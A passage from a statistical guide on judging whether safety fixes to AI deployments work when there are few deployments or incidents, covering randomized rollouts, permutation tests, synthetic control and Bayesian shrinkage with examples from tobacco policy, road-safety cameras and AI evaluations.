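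| Compare the changed unit with its own past | Its ups and downs follow a stable pattern, and distant periods are nearly unrelated | At least 19 earlier periods to reach 0.05 |
| Set a limit on how much noisier the changed unit can be | Each unit's average is roughly normal, and the team can defend the limit | One changed unit is enough |
| Use stricter permutation thresholds | Units are independent, with roughly normal averages | Five changed and five unchanged units for a 5% test |
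| Flip the signs of the estimated effects | Errors are symmetric, and the expected effect is the same in every unit | Six changed units for a 5% test, and usually many unchanged ones |

A company with dozens of deployments can use the unchanged ones to estimate how noise depends on traffic, so rescaling is the natural choice there. Comparing a deployment with its own past avoids the question of whether deployments are alike, but regression to the mean will bias the comparison if the team acted because of an unusually bad week.

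*Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) develops the method that assumes a limit on how noisy the changed unit can be. A team can also use it in reverse to find how much noisier the changed deployment would have to be before the result stopped being significant. If the answer is 1.2 times, a small difference in traffic could undo the finding, whereas a finding that holds up to five times is much safer.

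Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, calculated how much unequal noise can distort a permutation test. With three changed and three unchanged units, the most extreme ranking has a nominal p-value of 0.05, but his upper bound on how often a change with no effect could produce it is 17%. His computations suggest that the true limit is 12.5%, which is still too high for a 10% test. With five of each, a 5% test is possible, but it requires an ordinary p-value of about 0.016 or lower.

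A sign-flipping test starts with an estimated effect for each changed unit, such as its result minus the average of the unchanged units. If the change did nothing and the errors are symmetric, each estimate was as likely to be positive as negative. The team can therefore recompute the average effect under every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is 1/16 with five changed units and 1/32 with six.

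Alvarez and colleagues recommend choosing the method whose assumptions are most believable for the case. A team that can't decide between several methods may report the p-value from each and rely on the largest. This is safe as long as at least one of the methods is valid, but including a very cautious method can hide a real improvement.

### Designs to choose in advance

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by using chance to decide where or when a change arrives.

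| Design | Example | Possible assignments | Lowest one-sided p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of deployments | Three of six | 20 | 0.050 |
| Rollout one at a time, in random order | Four deployments | 24 | 0.042 |
| Rollout in random waves | Six deployments in three waves of two | 90 | 0.011 |
| Random start date | One deployment, 20 possible dates | 20 | 0.050 |
| Separate random start dates | Two deployments, five possible dates each | 25 | 0.040 |
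| Switching on and off | Eight blocks of time, four of them on | 70 | 0.014 |

Randomising the order of a rollout is often the easiest option, because every deployment still gets the change. Medical researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* trial. *The randomization-induced risk of a trial failing to attain its target power* explains that every group starts without the treatment and ends with it, and only the timing of each group's switch is random. If the groups differ in size, some orders can give much less power than others. A team can simulate the orders beforehand and exclude the worst ones, as long as it also leaves them out of the permutation test.

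The analysis should compare deployments in the same week. Later weeks have more changed deployments, so comparing all changed weeks with all unchanged ones would count any general improvement over time as an effect of the filter. *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, a trial of an electronic tool for diagnosing childhood illness in Burkina Faso, used one summary per district at each step. It compared districts with and without the tool, combined the comparisons in a weighted average, and tested the result by permutation.

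More elaborate models are riskier with few groups. *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* reports simulations of small stepped-wedge trials in which no common method both avoided bias and kept the false alarm rate to 5%. *Robust analysis of stepped wedge trials using cluster‐level summaries within periods* notes that, with few groups, models of individual yes-or-no outcomes are less robust than group summaries.

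With a single deployment, the team can choose the start date at random. This also guards against regression to the mean, because a bad week can no longer trigger the change. *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* (2026) notes that the number of possible assignments depends on the number of units and eligible dates, not directly on the length of the record. A year of logs therefore doesn't help much if the change could have started on only five Mondays. Neighbouring dates also divide the record almost identically, so with a dozen failures, several dates may fit the data about as well as the real one.

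If there are several deployments, the team can instead shuffle a fixed list of start dates among them. *Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments* (2026) gives a test of the sharp null for such experiments. Eight deployments starting on eight different dates have 40,320 possible orders. Instead of listing them all, a team can draw B orders at random and calculate

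p = (1 + number of drawn orders at least as extreme as the real one) / (1 + B)

Switching a safeguard on and off can produce many assignments from a single system. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that, under the sharp null, the p-value is valid for any number of units and periods. The main difficulty is carryover from one block of time to the next. An agent may keep files or memories from a block without the safeguard, or an attacker may reuse a trick that worked then. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) provides a test for when carryover lasts no longer than a known number of periods and future switches don't affect present behaviour. A simpler precaution is to leave out the start of each block, if the team is confident that carryover ends by then.

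### The limit on withholding a safeguard

Randomising the order of a rollout means delaying the safeguard in some deployments, which allows extra failures if the safeguard works. In a rollout to four deployments at one-week intervals, the deployments wait zero, one, two and three weeks, a total of six deployment-weeks. If each has one failure every two weeks and the safeguard would prevent half of them, the delay causes 1.5 extra failures on average. This may be acceptable for the sake of learning whether the safeguard works if the failures are badly formatted emails. If they are break-ins to other companies' systems, the developer should install the safeguard everywhere at once and accept weaker evidence.

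A developer should therefore withhold a safeguard from real users only if the possible harm is minor and the developer is unsure whether the safeguard does more good than harm, or if it can't yet be installed everywhere. In that last case, randomizing the order of installation adds no delay overall, but deployments at clearly greater risk should still go first. If one of five deployments has priority, the other four can still switch in 24 different orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

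The chance of a lower p-value does not justify turning off a safeguard that already seems to prevent serious harm. The team can instead run that experiment in an isolated test environment with simulated users. Before a live rollout, the team should decide which failures would lead it to end the experiment and give everyone the safeguard. The permutation test remains valid after an early stop if the team applies the same stopping rule to every order it considers.

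## Synthetic control when one deployment changed

If a company changes only one deployment, each unchanged deployment may be a poor comparison on its own, because it has different users or is growing at a different pace. *Synthetic control* builds a better comparison from a weighted average of several unchanged deployments, with weights chosen so that the average closely follows the changed deployment's record before the change. Economists developed the method to study policies that only one state or region had adopted.

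### Building the comparison

The unchanged deployments that can be included in the average are called *donors*. Suppose a company adds a filter to one deployment at the end of month four and has three donors. The table shows flagged sessions per 10,000.

| Deployment | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 (after) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed | 20 | 24 | 22 | 26 | 18 |
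| Donor A | 30 | 36 | 32 | 40 | 38 |
| Donor B | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Donor C | 25 | 20 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Half A, half B | 20 | 24 | 22 | 26 | 26 |

The analysis has four steps:

1. Choose donors that resemble the changed deployment and did not receive the change or anything like it.
2. Using only the months before the change, find the weights that make the donors' average match the changed deployment most closely.
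3. Apply the same weights to the donors' results after the change. This gives the estimated counterfactual.
4. Subtract the counterfactual from the changed deployment's actual result.

If Y₁ₜ is the changed deployment's result in period t, Yⱼₜ is donor j's result, and the change comes after period T₀, step 2 chooses the weights wⱼ that minimise

Σ (Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ)², for t from 1 to T₀

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. In the example, A and B each get a weight of one half and C gets zero, which matches the first four months exactly. The counterfactual for month five is 26, so the estimated effect is 18 − 26 = −8. A plain before-and-after comparison would show a fall of only 5, from an earlier average of 23, because it misses the rise that A and B suggest was coming.

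The limits on the weights keep the estimate within the range of the donors' results. They also usually give weight to only a few donors, so people who know the deployments can check whether the combination makes sense. Abadie (2021) adds in *Using Synthetic Controls* that a researcher can publish the weights before the change happens, which prevents anyone from choosing donors to suit the result.

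The match can include other features, such as the share of sessions in which an agent uses outside tools. The researcher then has to decide how much each feature matters, for example by fitting the weights on the first part of the record and checking which features best predict the second part.

More donors can reduce the noise in the estimate, but only up to a point. If every deployment has independent noise with variance σ², Doudchenko, Khosravi and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Design*, give the expected squared error for one later period as

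(remaining mismatch)² + σ²(1 + Σ wⱼ²)

With two equally weighted donors, the noise term is 1.5σ², and with ten it is 1.1σ². It can never fall below σ², because adding donors doesn't reduce the changed deployment's own noise.

### When the gap is an effect

The gap measures the effect of the change only if the weighted donors would have kept tracking the changed deployment had it not changed. A close match over a long period before the change makes this more believable. Hidden factors, such as the mix of users or the popularity of a new attack, may affect the deployments to different degrees. If the weighted donors respond to these factors differently from the changed deployment, the two will eventually diverge, so they are unlikely to match over a long record. They could easily match over a short, noisy one by luck. Adding donors increases this risk because it gives the procedure more ways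 to fit the noise.

The change must also not affect the donors. If it does, the comparison contains part of the effect. Nothing else important can happen to the changed deployment alone at about the same time, because the estimate would include that event's effect too.

Finally, the method requires that nobody react before the official start date. If users hear about a new filter a week early and change their behaviour, the last week of the "before" period already contains some of its effect. Abadie recommends using an earlier start date in such cases. This does little harm, because the method estimates a separate effect for each period, and the first few estimates can be zero.

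### California's tobacco programme

In November 1988 California's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated the proposition's effect on cigarette sales using annual data from 1970 to 2000. They removed four states that had introduced their own tobacco programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia, leaving 38 donor states.

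Only five donor states received any weight: Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%). The researchers matched California to its synthetic version on cigarette sales in three earlier years, cigarette prices, income, beer consumption and the share of young people. Cigarette sales in 1988 were 90.1 packs per person in California and 91.6 in its synthetic version, compared with an average of 114.2 in the donor states.

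California's sales fell below those of synthetic California soon after the law passed. From 1989 to 2000, annual sales averaged almost 20 packs per person lower, a reduction of about 25%. By 2000 the gap was 26 packs. An earlier regression study compared California with the rest of the country and estimated a reduction of 14 packs by 1997, while the synthetic control estimate for that year was 24. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the earlier study's comparison group, which included states that later adopted similar programmes.

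To see whether chance could produce a gap this large, the researchers ran a *placebo test*. For each of the 38 donor states, they pretended that state had passed the law instead, built a synthetic version of the state, and measured the gap after 1988.

This ranking needs an adjustment because some states have no good match. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any donor in every year before the law, so no average of other states could reach its level. Its synthetic version was off by nearly 59 packs in a typical year before 1988. A large gap in New Hampshire after 1988 therefore doesn't show how large a gap chance could produce in a state that the method can match well.

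Abadie and colleagues therefore divided each state's average squared gap after the law by its average squared gap before it. California's squared gap averaged about 3 before the law, a typical miss of 1.7 packs, and was about 130 times as large afterwards. None of the 38 donor states had a ratio that high, so California ranked first of 39, which gives p = 1/39, or 0.026. Abadie's later article uses the square root of this ratio, about 11 for California, and the ranking is the same.

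### Few donors and a poor fit

Like any permutation test, this ranking has a minimum p-value, which is 0.10 with nine donors. Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, get a finer scale by comparing the changed unit with every pair of donors. For each group of three, they build synthetic versions of all three units from the units outside the group. The p-value is the share of groups in which the changed unit does not have the largest error ratio. California's 38 donors form 703 pairs, and its error ratio was not the largest in 17 of those comparisons, so its p-value is 0.024.

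Despite the finer scale, the proven limit on false alarms with nine donors and a threshold of 0.05 is 10% rather than 5%, though the actual rate can be lower. In simulations with 30 states, Lei and Sudijono found false-alarm rates below 2% at a threshold of 0.02, a threshold the ordinary test could not have reached. But those simulations used cigarette sales, which are much smoother than most records of AI failures.

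Both tests also assume that every unit was equally likely to receive the change. Lei and Sudijono calculated that California's result might lose significance at the 5% level if the chances differed from equal by more than a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. They regard this as moderately robust, but a developer that patches its worst deployment first could easily exceed that factor.

Another problem is that the worst deployment may lie outside the range of the donors, as New Hampshire did. A common remedy is to subtract each unit's own average and match only the ups and downs. But the changed unit may still be drifting away from its donors, and that drift can be mistaken for an effect.

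Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, deals with this by splitting the record before the change in two. The early part determines the weights, and the later part shows how the gap behaves in periods the weights were not chosen to fit. In the simplest version, the researcher fits a straight line through the later gaps and extends it past the change. The estimated effect is the average distance between the actual gaps after the change and this line. The interval around the estimate allows for noise and for a stated amount of bending in the line.

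Splitting the record matters because weights fitted to a set of periods make the noise in those periods look too small. Spruk simulated 14 donors and 11 periods before the change. When the same periods supplied both the weights and the noise estimate, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only 82% of the time with a correct allowance for drift, and 29% without one. The split method with a straight line reached 95% coverage, but only 77% when shocks to the changed unit persisted from one period to the next.

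The split method gives a much weaker result for California than the placebo ranking does. With weights from the 1970s and a line fitted through the gaps of 1980 to 1988, the estimated reduction is 8.1 packs, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.1. If the line could bend enough to shift the average by one pack, the interval would include zero. The gaps bent more than that in 34 of the 38 donor states. Spruk used only cigarette sales, without prices or the other predictors, so this does not overturn the original study, but it shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how California's sales would have moved relative to those of other states over the following decade.

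Spruk also considers using the donors' placebo errors to set the allowance for drift. This can reduce coverage by up to 1/(J + 1), where J is the number of donors, so no version of this method can guarantee 95% coverage with fewer than 20 donors. The next table compares what each method guarantees with nine donors and a nominal error rate of 5%.

| Method | Guarantee with nine donors | Main assumptions |
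| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary placebo ranking | No false alarms at 0.05, but no chance of detecting an effect either | Every unit was equally likely to receive the change |
| Comparison with pairs of donors | At most 10% false alarms | Every unit was equally likely to receive the change |
| Split record, with a stated limit on bending | At least 95% coverage | The limit is correct, and the noise is normal, independent between periods and equally large before and after the change |
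| Split record, with drift limited by the donors' placebo errors | At least 85% coverage | The changed unit's error is no more likely than any donor's to be the largest, drift follows a straight line, and the noise is as above |

A team with few donors but a long record should therefore prefer the split method with a stated limit. The method's guarantee does not depend on the number of donors, though the team has to defend the limit. The team also needs enough periods late in the record before the change to measure the noise. The mathematical minimum is three, but that gives intervals too wide to be useful.

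### Finding donors among AI deployments

None of the studies named in this section applies synthetic control to a safeguard on an AI model. Companies do use similar methods to test other changes on whole regions. Doudchenko and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a change on a whole city because the change may affect the supply of drivers. An AI developer could use regions, products or groups of business customers as its units.

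Model updates are the first difficulty. An update that reaches every deployment at once leaves no donors for judging the update itself, as with Waymo's recall. It can also bias the estimate for another change made around the same time. Suppose one product gets a new filter on 1 March and every product gets a new model on 8 March. If the model reduces failures by the same amount everywhere, its effect cancels out in the comparison with the donors. But if the changed product is a coding agent and the new model is especially good at coding, the filter's estimated effect will include the model's extra improvement. A close match before the change does little to prevent this error unless the products have been through similar updates before. And because developers replace models so often, a long record may consist of several short ones from quite different systems.

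Deployments also share safeguards and attackers. If the new filter leads the company to ban abusive accounts everywhere, failures will fall in the donors too, and the estimated effect will be too small. If attackers move to unprotected products, the estimate will be too large. Suppose the changed product and two equally weighted donors each face 20 attacks a week, and the filter drives away six attackers who each make one attack a week, with three moving to each donor. The changed product now has 14 attacks and its synthetic version has 23. The estimated effect is a reduction of nine, although the product lost only six and the company still faces 60 in total. A team can drop the donors that attackers are most likely to move to, but the remaining donors may match the changed product less well.

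Severe failures are usually too rare to provide a meaningful match. Suppose the changed deployment had one failure in the four months before the change. If 20 donors each average one failure every four months, independently of one another, there is an 85% chance that at least one has exactly the same month-by-month record. The procedure could give that donor all the weight and produce a perfect fit by coincidence. The error ratio would also be useless, because it would require dividing by zero.

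A developer that can choose where to introduce a change can avoid some of these problems. Doudchenko and colleagues propose using optimisation to choose the units to change and the weights together, so that the unchanged units match the changed ones well. In simulations based on unemployment in US states, this gave smaller errors than choosing the units at random. Because the units are not chosen at random, the usual justification for an ordinary permutation test no longer applies, so they use a test that rearranges time periods instead.

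### Using precursors of severe failures

Blocked attempts and flagged sessions are much more common than severe incidents, so their records are easier to match. Suppose a deployment has 400 attempted break-ins a month, and one in 1,000 succeeds. If a change halves the attempts, the monthly count falls by 200, which is ten times its standard deviation if the attempts are independent. The expected number of successful break-ins over six months falls from 2.4 to 1.2, a drop smaller than that count's standard deviation of about 1.5.

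To draw a conclusion about severe incidents, the team has to rely on the relationship

severe incidents = precursors × share of precursors that become severe

Halving the precursors halves the severe incidents only if the same share of precursors become severe. A filter might stop the 200 clumsiest attempts and none of the skilled ones. The share that succeeds would then double to one in 500, and there would be as many break-ins as before. The team can hardly check this from the severe incidents. With two successes in 2,000 attempts, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 280, which is too wide to detect a doubling. The team would learn more by reading a random sample of attempts from before and after the change to see whether the remaining attempts get further.

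The precursor also has to suit the safeguard. A new blocking monitor raises the number of blocked attempts by design, so that number is a poor measure of whether the monitor worked. Total attempts are a poor measure for network isolation because isolation should barely change them.

Several precursors can be better than one. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Improve the Synthetic Control Method* (Sun, Ben-Michael and Feller, 2025) proposes using one set of weights for several outcomes, found, for example, by matching their average. If the same hidden factors drive all the outcomes, averaging K of them divides the upper limit on the bias by roughly √K, so averaging four would roughly halve that limit. For an AI deployment, the outcomes might be attempted break-ins, flagged sessions, user complaints and refused tool calls, each adjusted for its scale before averaging.

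The team could also apply weights fitted on precursors to the donors' severe incidents to estimate how many severe incidents the changed deployment would have had without the safeguard. This would not require assuming that the safeguard leaves the share unchanged, but it would still require the same factors to drive precursors and severe incidents. The numbers after the change would also still be small, with perhaps one actual incident to compare with an estimate of 2.4.

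### Community Notes on X

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write fact-checks, which appear under a post once enough raters with differing views find them helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts on which users had proposed notes in spring 2023. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them, and the other 33,321 served as donors.

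For each post with a note, the researchers built a synthetic version that matched its views, likes, replies and reposts before the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes gained 46% fewer reposts, 44% fewer likes, 22% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than their synthetic versions. Many notes appeared after a post had already spread, so total reposts since publication were only about 12% lower.

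Posts that earn a note may differ from those that don't, for example by being more obviously false. To check whether the two groups were already diverging, Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour. An existing trend is therefore less likely to explain the result, but something that happened at the same time as the note, such as a news story debunking the post, still could. An experiment by X also found that notes made individual users 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts, which supports a real effect.

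The study averaged thousands of estimates, which a company that changes one deployment cannot do. The average post lost 259 reposts, with a 95% interval from 232 to 285. If the errors for different posts were independent and equally large, the margin of error for a single post would be about 82 times as wide, or roughly 2,200 reposts. That is almost as many as the average post would have received without a note.

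## Bayesian shrinkage: borrowing evidence from similar systems

Synthetic control needs a fairly long record, but *Bayesian shrinkage* can work with a single month of data from several similar systems. It pulls each system's estimated failure rate toward the group's average, more strongly for systems with less data.

Suppose the system with nine failures before a fix and three after it is one of six similar deployments with equal traffic. In the month before the fix, the six had 9, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 failures, or four on average. Shrinkage puts the worst deployment's usual monthly rate somewhere between four and nine. The rate is probably below nine because the team picked out that deployment for its bad month, and probably above four because some deployments really are worse than others.

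### Models for counts and trials

The *gamma–Poisson model* assumes that each deployment has its own true failure rate λ and that its failures happen independently at that rate. It also assumes that the true rates in the group follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with mean μ and shape κ. The variance of the true rates is μ²/κ, so a larger κ means the deployments are more alike.

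If a deployment has x failures in exposure T, the posterior for its true rate is another gamma distribution, with mean

(κ + x) / (κ/μ + T) = wμ + (1 − w)(x/T), where w = κ / (κ + μT)

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the group's rate, μ, and the deployment's own rate, x/T. The weight on μ, w, is also the share of the variation between observed rates that comes from chance, so the estimate stays close to μ when most of the variation is due to chance.

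In the example, μ is 4 and the standard deviation of the true rates is about 2 (the next subsection explains this figure), so κ is 4. With one month of data, w is one half, and the estimate for the worst deployment is 6.5 failures a month. The drop to three failures after the fix is then 54% rather than 67%. If the fix did nothing, the chance of three or fewer failures would be 17%, compared with 7.3% in the coin-toss calculation. With four months of data, w would fall to 0.2.

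The *beta–binomial model* does the same for failures out of a known number of trials. The true failure probabilities in the group follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/(a + b). After f failures in n trials, the estimate is

(a + f) / (a + b + n)

The group's average has weight (a + b)/(a + b + n), so the prior counts for as much as a + b earlier trials. Suppose an agent fails in six of 20 attacks, while similar agents fail in 10% on average. If a is 2 and b is 18, the estimate is 8/40, or 20%, halfway between the agent's own rate of 30% and the group's 10%.

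A prior from similar systems also helps with rare failures. If similar agents fail once in 1,000 runs, and that experience is weighted as 1,000 trials, the estimated failure rate after 20 clean runs is 1 in 1,020. A uniform prior would give 1 in 22. The estimate should hardly move from the prior, because 20 runs provide almost no evidence about a failure this rare.

A well-known demonstration of shrinkage, by the statisticians Efron and Morris, uses baseball players' batting averages from 1970. Pulling each player's average toward the group's gave better estimates than using the player's own average unchanged. Kurz (2019) reworks the example in *Stein's Paradox and What Partial Pooling Can Do For You*.

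### Learning how much the group varies

The standard deviation of 2 came from the six counts, whose variance is 8. If the deployments had identical true rates, the variance would be about equal to the mean, 4, so the other 4 is an estimate of the real variance between deployments. *Empirical Bayes* estimates the group's distribution this way and then treats it as known. A full *hierarchical model* instead puts a prior on the group's mean and spread, and averages over all the values that fit the data.

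The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Models and Partial Pooling* explains that the model estimates the amount of pulling from the data, so the analyst does not choose it. That is a fair description with fifty deployments, but six give very little information about how much to pull. Even if the six deployments had identical true rates, their counts would vary at least as much as we observed about 8% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the standard deviation of the true rates runs from zero to 6.6. Across that interval, the estimate for the worst deployment ranges from 4.0 to 8.6, and the estimated reduction in failures from the fix ranges from 25% to 65%. With thirty deployments that had the same average and variance, the estimate for that deployment would range from 5.1 to 7.6.

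A single deployment can also change the answer completely. Without the worst one, the other five average three failures with a variance of 2.5, which is less than chance alone would normally produce. Empirical Bayes would then estimate no difference between the deployments and shrink the nine to three, so the fix would appear to have done nothing.

With so few groups, the prior on the spread between groups matters a lot. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, found serious problems with a popular prior meant to be uninformative. He suggested a uniform prior on the standard deviation or, when there are few groups, a half-t prior, which favours smaller values. The lecture notes *Random effects ANOVA* add that the uniform prior works only with at least three groups. By 2018, in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters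 to improve computation*, Gelman favoured a half-normal prior, which makes very large spreads less likely. He also described priors that keep a single best estimate of the spread from being exactly zero. A team with six deployments should try several reasonable priors and report how much the estimated effect changes.

### What a bad road junction would have done anyway

Road-safety engineers have used empirical Bayes since the 1980s, because authorities usually treat sites that have just had many crashes. According to Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, it makes estimates more precise when a site has only two or three years of crash history, and it corrects for regression to the mean. Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar (2016), in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration, describe a procedure that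 comes down to five steps:

1. Find untreated sites that resemble the treated ones.
2. Use them to build a model that predicts crashes from traffic and other features of a site.
3. Adjust the predictions for each year's general conditions, such as the weather and how fully people report crashes.
4. For each treated site, take a weighted average of the predicted and observed crashes before the treatment.
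5. Scale this average to the later period and compare it with the crashes that happened.

*Statistical Advice* (Maher, 2013), a report on Scotland's speed cameras, works through one site that had eight injury collisions in the three years before it got a camera and ten in the eight years from 2004. The model predicted 6.12 collisions for the first period. With a shape parameter of 1.92, the formula for w above gives that prediction a weight of 0.24, so the adjusted baseline is 7.55. The later period was longer, but Scottish roads were becoming safer, so the expected number of collisions without the camera was 2.19 times the baseline, or 16.5. The actual ten were 39.5% fewer than that, compared with 43% fewer using the raw baseline.

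The correction is small here because the site was only slightly worse than predicted. If the model had predicted two collisions, the estimate would have shrunk from eight to 5.1.

### Speed cameras in Britain

The correction made a much larger difference in an official evaluation of Britain's camera programme. Authorities had chosen many of the sites partly because of recent collisions, and often used the years of those collisions as the baseline. Maher and the road-safety researcher Linda Mountain had enough data to apply empirical Bayes to 216 urban sites, where fatal and serious collisions had fallen by 54%. Maher and Mountain attributed 10 percentage points of this fall to the national trend, 34 to regression to the mean and 10 to the cameras.

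Those last 10 points amount to a reduction of about 18%, because for every 100 collisions in the baseline, 56 would have happened later without cameras and 46 did happen. Without the correction for regression to the mean, the reduction would have appeared to be about 50%. The correction was largest for the 164 sites with mobile cameras. *The effectiveness of speed cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reports that the estimated reduction there shrank from 51.6% to 17.6%, while the reduction at the 52 sites with fixed cameras shrank from 38.9% to 23.5%.

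Allsop thinks this correction probably went too far. The model's predictions came from ordinary roads with similar traffic, length and junctions, but camera sites also needed a history of speed-related collisions, so their usual collision rates were probably higher than the model predicted. He quotes an analyst who would gladly allow for regression to the mean if given an appropriate mean.

Allsop also checked for regression to the mean without relying on the model. Six camera partnerships supplied data from the three years before the baseline. Given those data and the national trend, their sites should have had about 681 serious collisions or casualties in the baseline years, but they had 910. Correcting for this excess lowers the estimated effect on deaths and serious injuries from 47% to 29% at fixed urban sites and from 35% to 13% at mobile ones. The six areas weren't representative,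 but the excess makes it hard to argue that regression to the mean was negligible.

Simulations provide clearer evidence because the true effect is known. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated ten years of crashes at sites that received no treatment. At the 50 sites with the most crashes in the first five years, crashes fell from 338 to 237 in the next five, an apparent 30% improvement. Empirical Bayes reduced this to 1%. In their real data on improved markings at 89 bends in Connecticut, it reduced the apparent fall in injury and fatal crashes from 42% to 25%.

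Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) used empirical Bayes to estimate that mobile cameras had reduced casualties in North Yorkshire and York by 36%. However, the method's intervals can be too narrow. *Mobile safety cameras*, a study of 56 sites in northern England, found it overconfident compared with a fully Bayesian analysis. *Reliable crash analysis* describes empirical Bayes as the field's preferred method but questions whether it performs best.

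An AI developer could predict each deployment's failures from its number of sessions, its users and the tools it gives the model. But if only the worst deployment can run commands on a customer's servers, a group of chat assistants is a poor reference for it.

Sometimes the developer can avoid the problem without a model. Maher cites a study of 906 road sites where at least six months passed between choosing the site and treating it. Crashes after treatment were 43% lower than in the period that led to the choice, but 23% lower than in the waiting period. If a team decides on a fix on 1 March and releases it on 1 April, March is a much fairer baseline than February, provided nobody took other precautions in March.

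### HiBayES and small evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for applying hierarchical models to AI evaluations. The framework can represent repeated attempts at a question, questions within a benchmark, benchmarks within a domain such as coding, and several AI models given the same tests. Estimates at each level shrink toward those at the level above.

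Their first dataset had two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions from four benchmarks. Claude scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Its average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model instead put its overall performance midway between the two domains, but simply averaging the two domain scores would also have corrected most of this imbalance. When the researchers compared Claude with GPT-4o, the hierarchical model found the same differences as ordinary t-tests, as expected, because shrinkage changes estimates little when each benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions.

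The second dataset is closer to the problem of a few incidents. Four models attempted 165 agentic tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Most tasks had success rates near zero or 100%, so ten attempts at one task gave much less information than ten attempts spread across different tasks. A beta–binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted the data better than a binomial model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also settled on a hierarchical beta–binomial model, with tasks grouped into benchmarks. Adding a level for domains made the fit slightly worse, so more levels are not always better.

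Luettgau and colleagues say HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their examples do not test this directly, because nobody knows the models' true success rates. Bowyer and colleagues provide some support. In their small simulated evaluations, the textbook intervals also failed when questions came in groups, even after the standard correction for grouping.

HiBayES treats two models as performing equally well if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky for safety work. Suppose an old version fails in 20 of 100 runs and a patched version fails in 1 of 5. With uniform priors, the intervals are about 13% to 29% and 4% to 64%. The first lies inside the second, so the versions would count as equivalent, although the patched version's failure rate could be several times lower or twice as high. A safer rule is to choose in advance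 how large a difference would matter and calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller than that.

Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, use earlier models differently. They ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, which showed how hard each question was for models of different ability. They then used which questions a new model answered correctly to calculate where it probably ranked among the six. With 20 questions, the method gave the most likely position a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, that probability fell below 50% for DeepSeek-R1, the model they examined most closely.

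DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 65% on the 20 questions, but the Bayesian method could separate them because it accounts for how hard each question is. In a safety test, a failure on an attack that almost every earlier version resisted would count more heavily against a system than a failure on an attack that beat them all. However, the paper doesn't independently check that the finer ranking is correct. The method also assumes that one scale of ability explains all the answers, but an agent can easily resist one kind of attack and be weak against another. The 20-question test also relied on 3,000 answers already collected from the six earlier models.

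### How a sceptic and an optimist read the same counts

The priors so far describe failure rates, but a team can also put a prior on the effect of the fix. Suppose a sceptic expects fixes of this kind to do nothing on average, and gives a 5% chance to a reduction of half or more. An optimist expects the fix to halve failures, and gives a 5% chance to no improvement. Both priors are normal curves for the logarithm of the rate ratio. The table shows the results of applying them to the nine failures before the fix and three after. It also includes a flat prior, which treats every value of that logarithm as equally likely.

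| Prior | Estimated fall in failures | Probability of any improvement | Probability that failures at least halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 30% | 85% | 16% |
| Optimistic | 56% | 99% | 64% |
| Flat | 69% | 97% | 77% |

Both people changed their views after seeing the counts. The sceptic's probability of any improvement rose from 50% to 85%, but the two still disagree about whether the fix halved failures. The flat prior gives the largest estimated effect of the three because it treats a 99% reduction as no less plausible than a small one. A team that uses a flat prior to avoid taking sides will therefore usually overestimate how well its fixes work.

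Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection that priors are subjective by noting that analysts have to state them, so others can criticise them. This is a good reason to prefer a stated prior to a hidden one, but it doesn't help a reader decide which row of the table to believe. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that a few responses per prompt were enough to keep the results from becoming more sensitive to the prior. However, that study combined results across a whole benchmark, and a team with twelve failures has much less data to combine.

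The best source for a prior is the record of earlier fixes. The blog post *Hey, check this out, it's really cool* recommends BASIE, a framework from education research that uses earlier results as the prior for interpreting a new evaluation. A developer could list its last twenty patches and how much each reduced failures. The prior would be too optimistic unless the developer included the patches nobody wrote up and corrected the old results for regression to the mean.

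When no such record exists, the team can report the prior that a reader would need in order to reach a given conclusion:

required prior odds = required posterior odds / likelihood ratio

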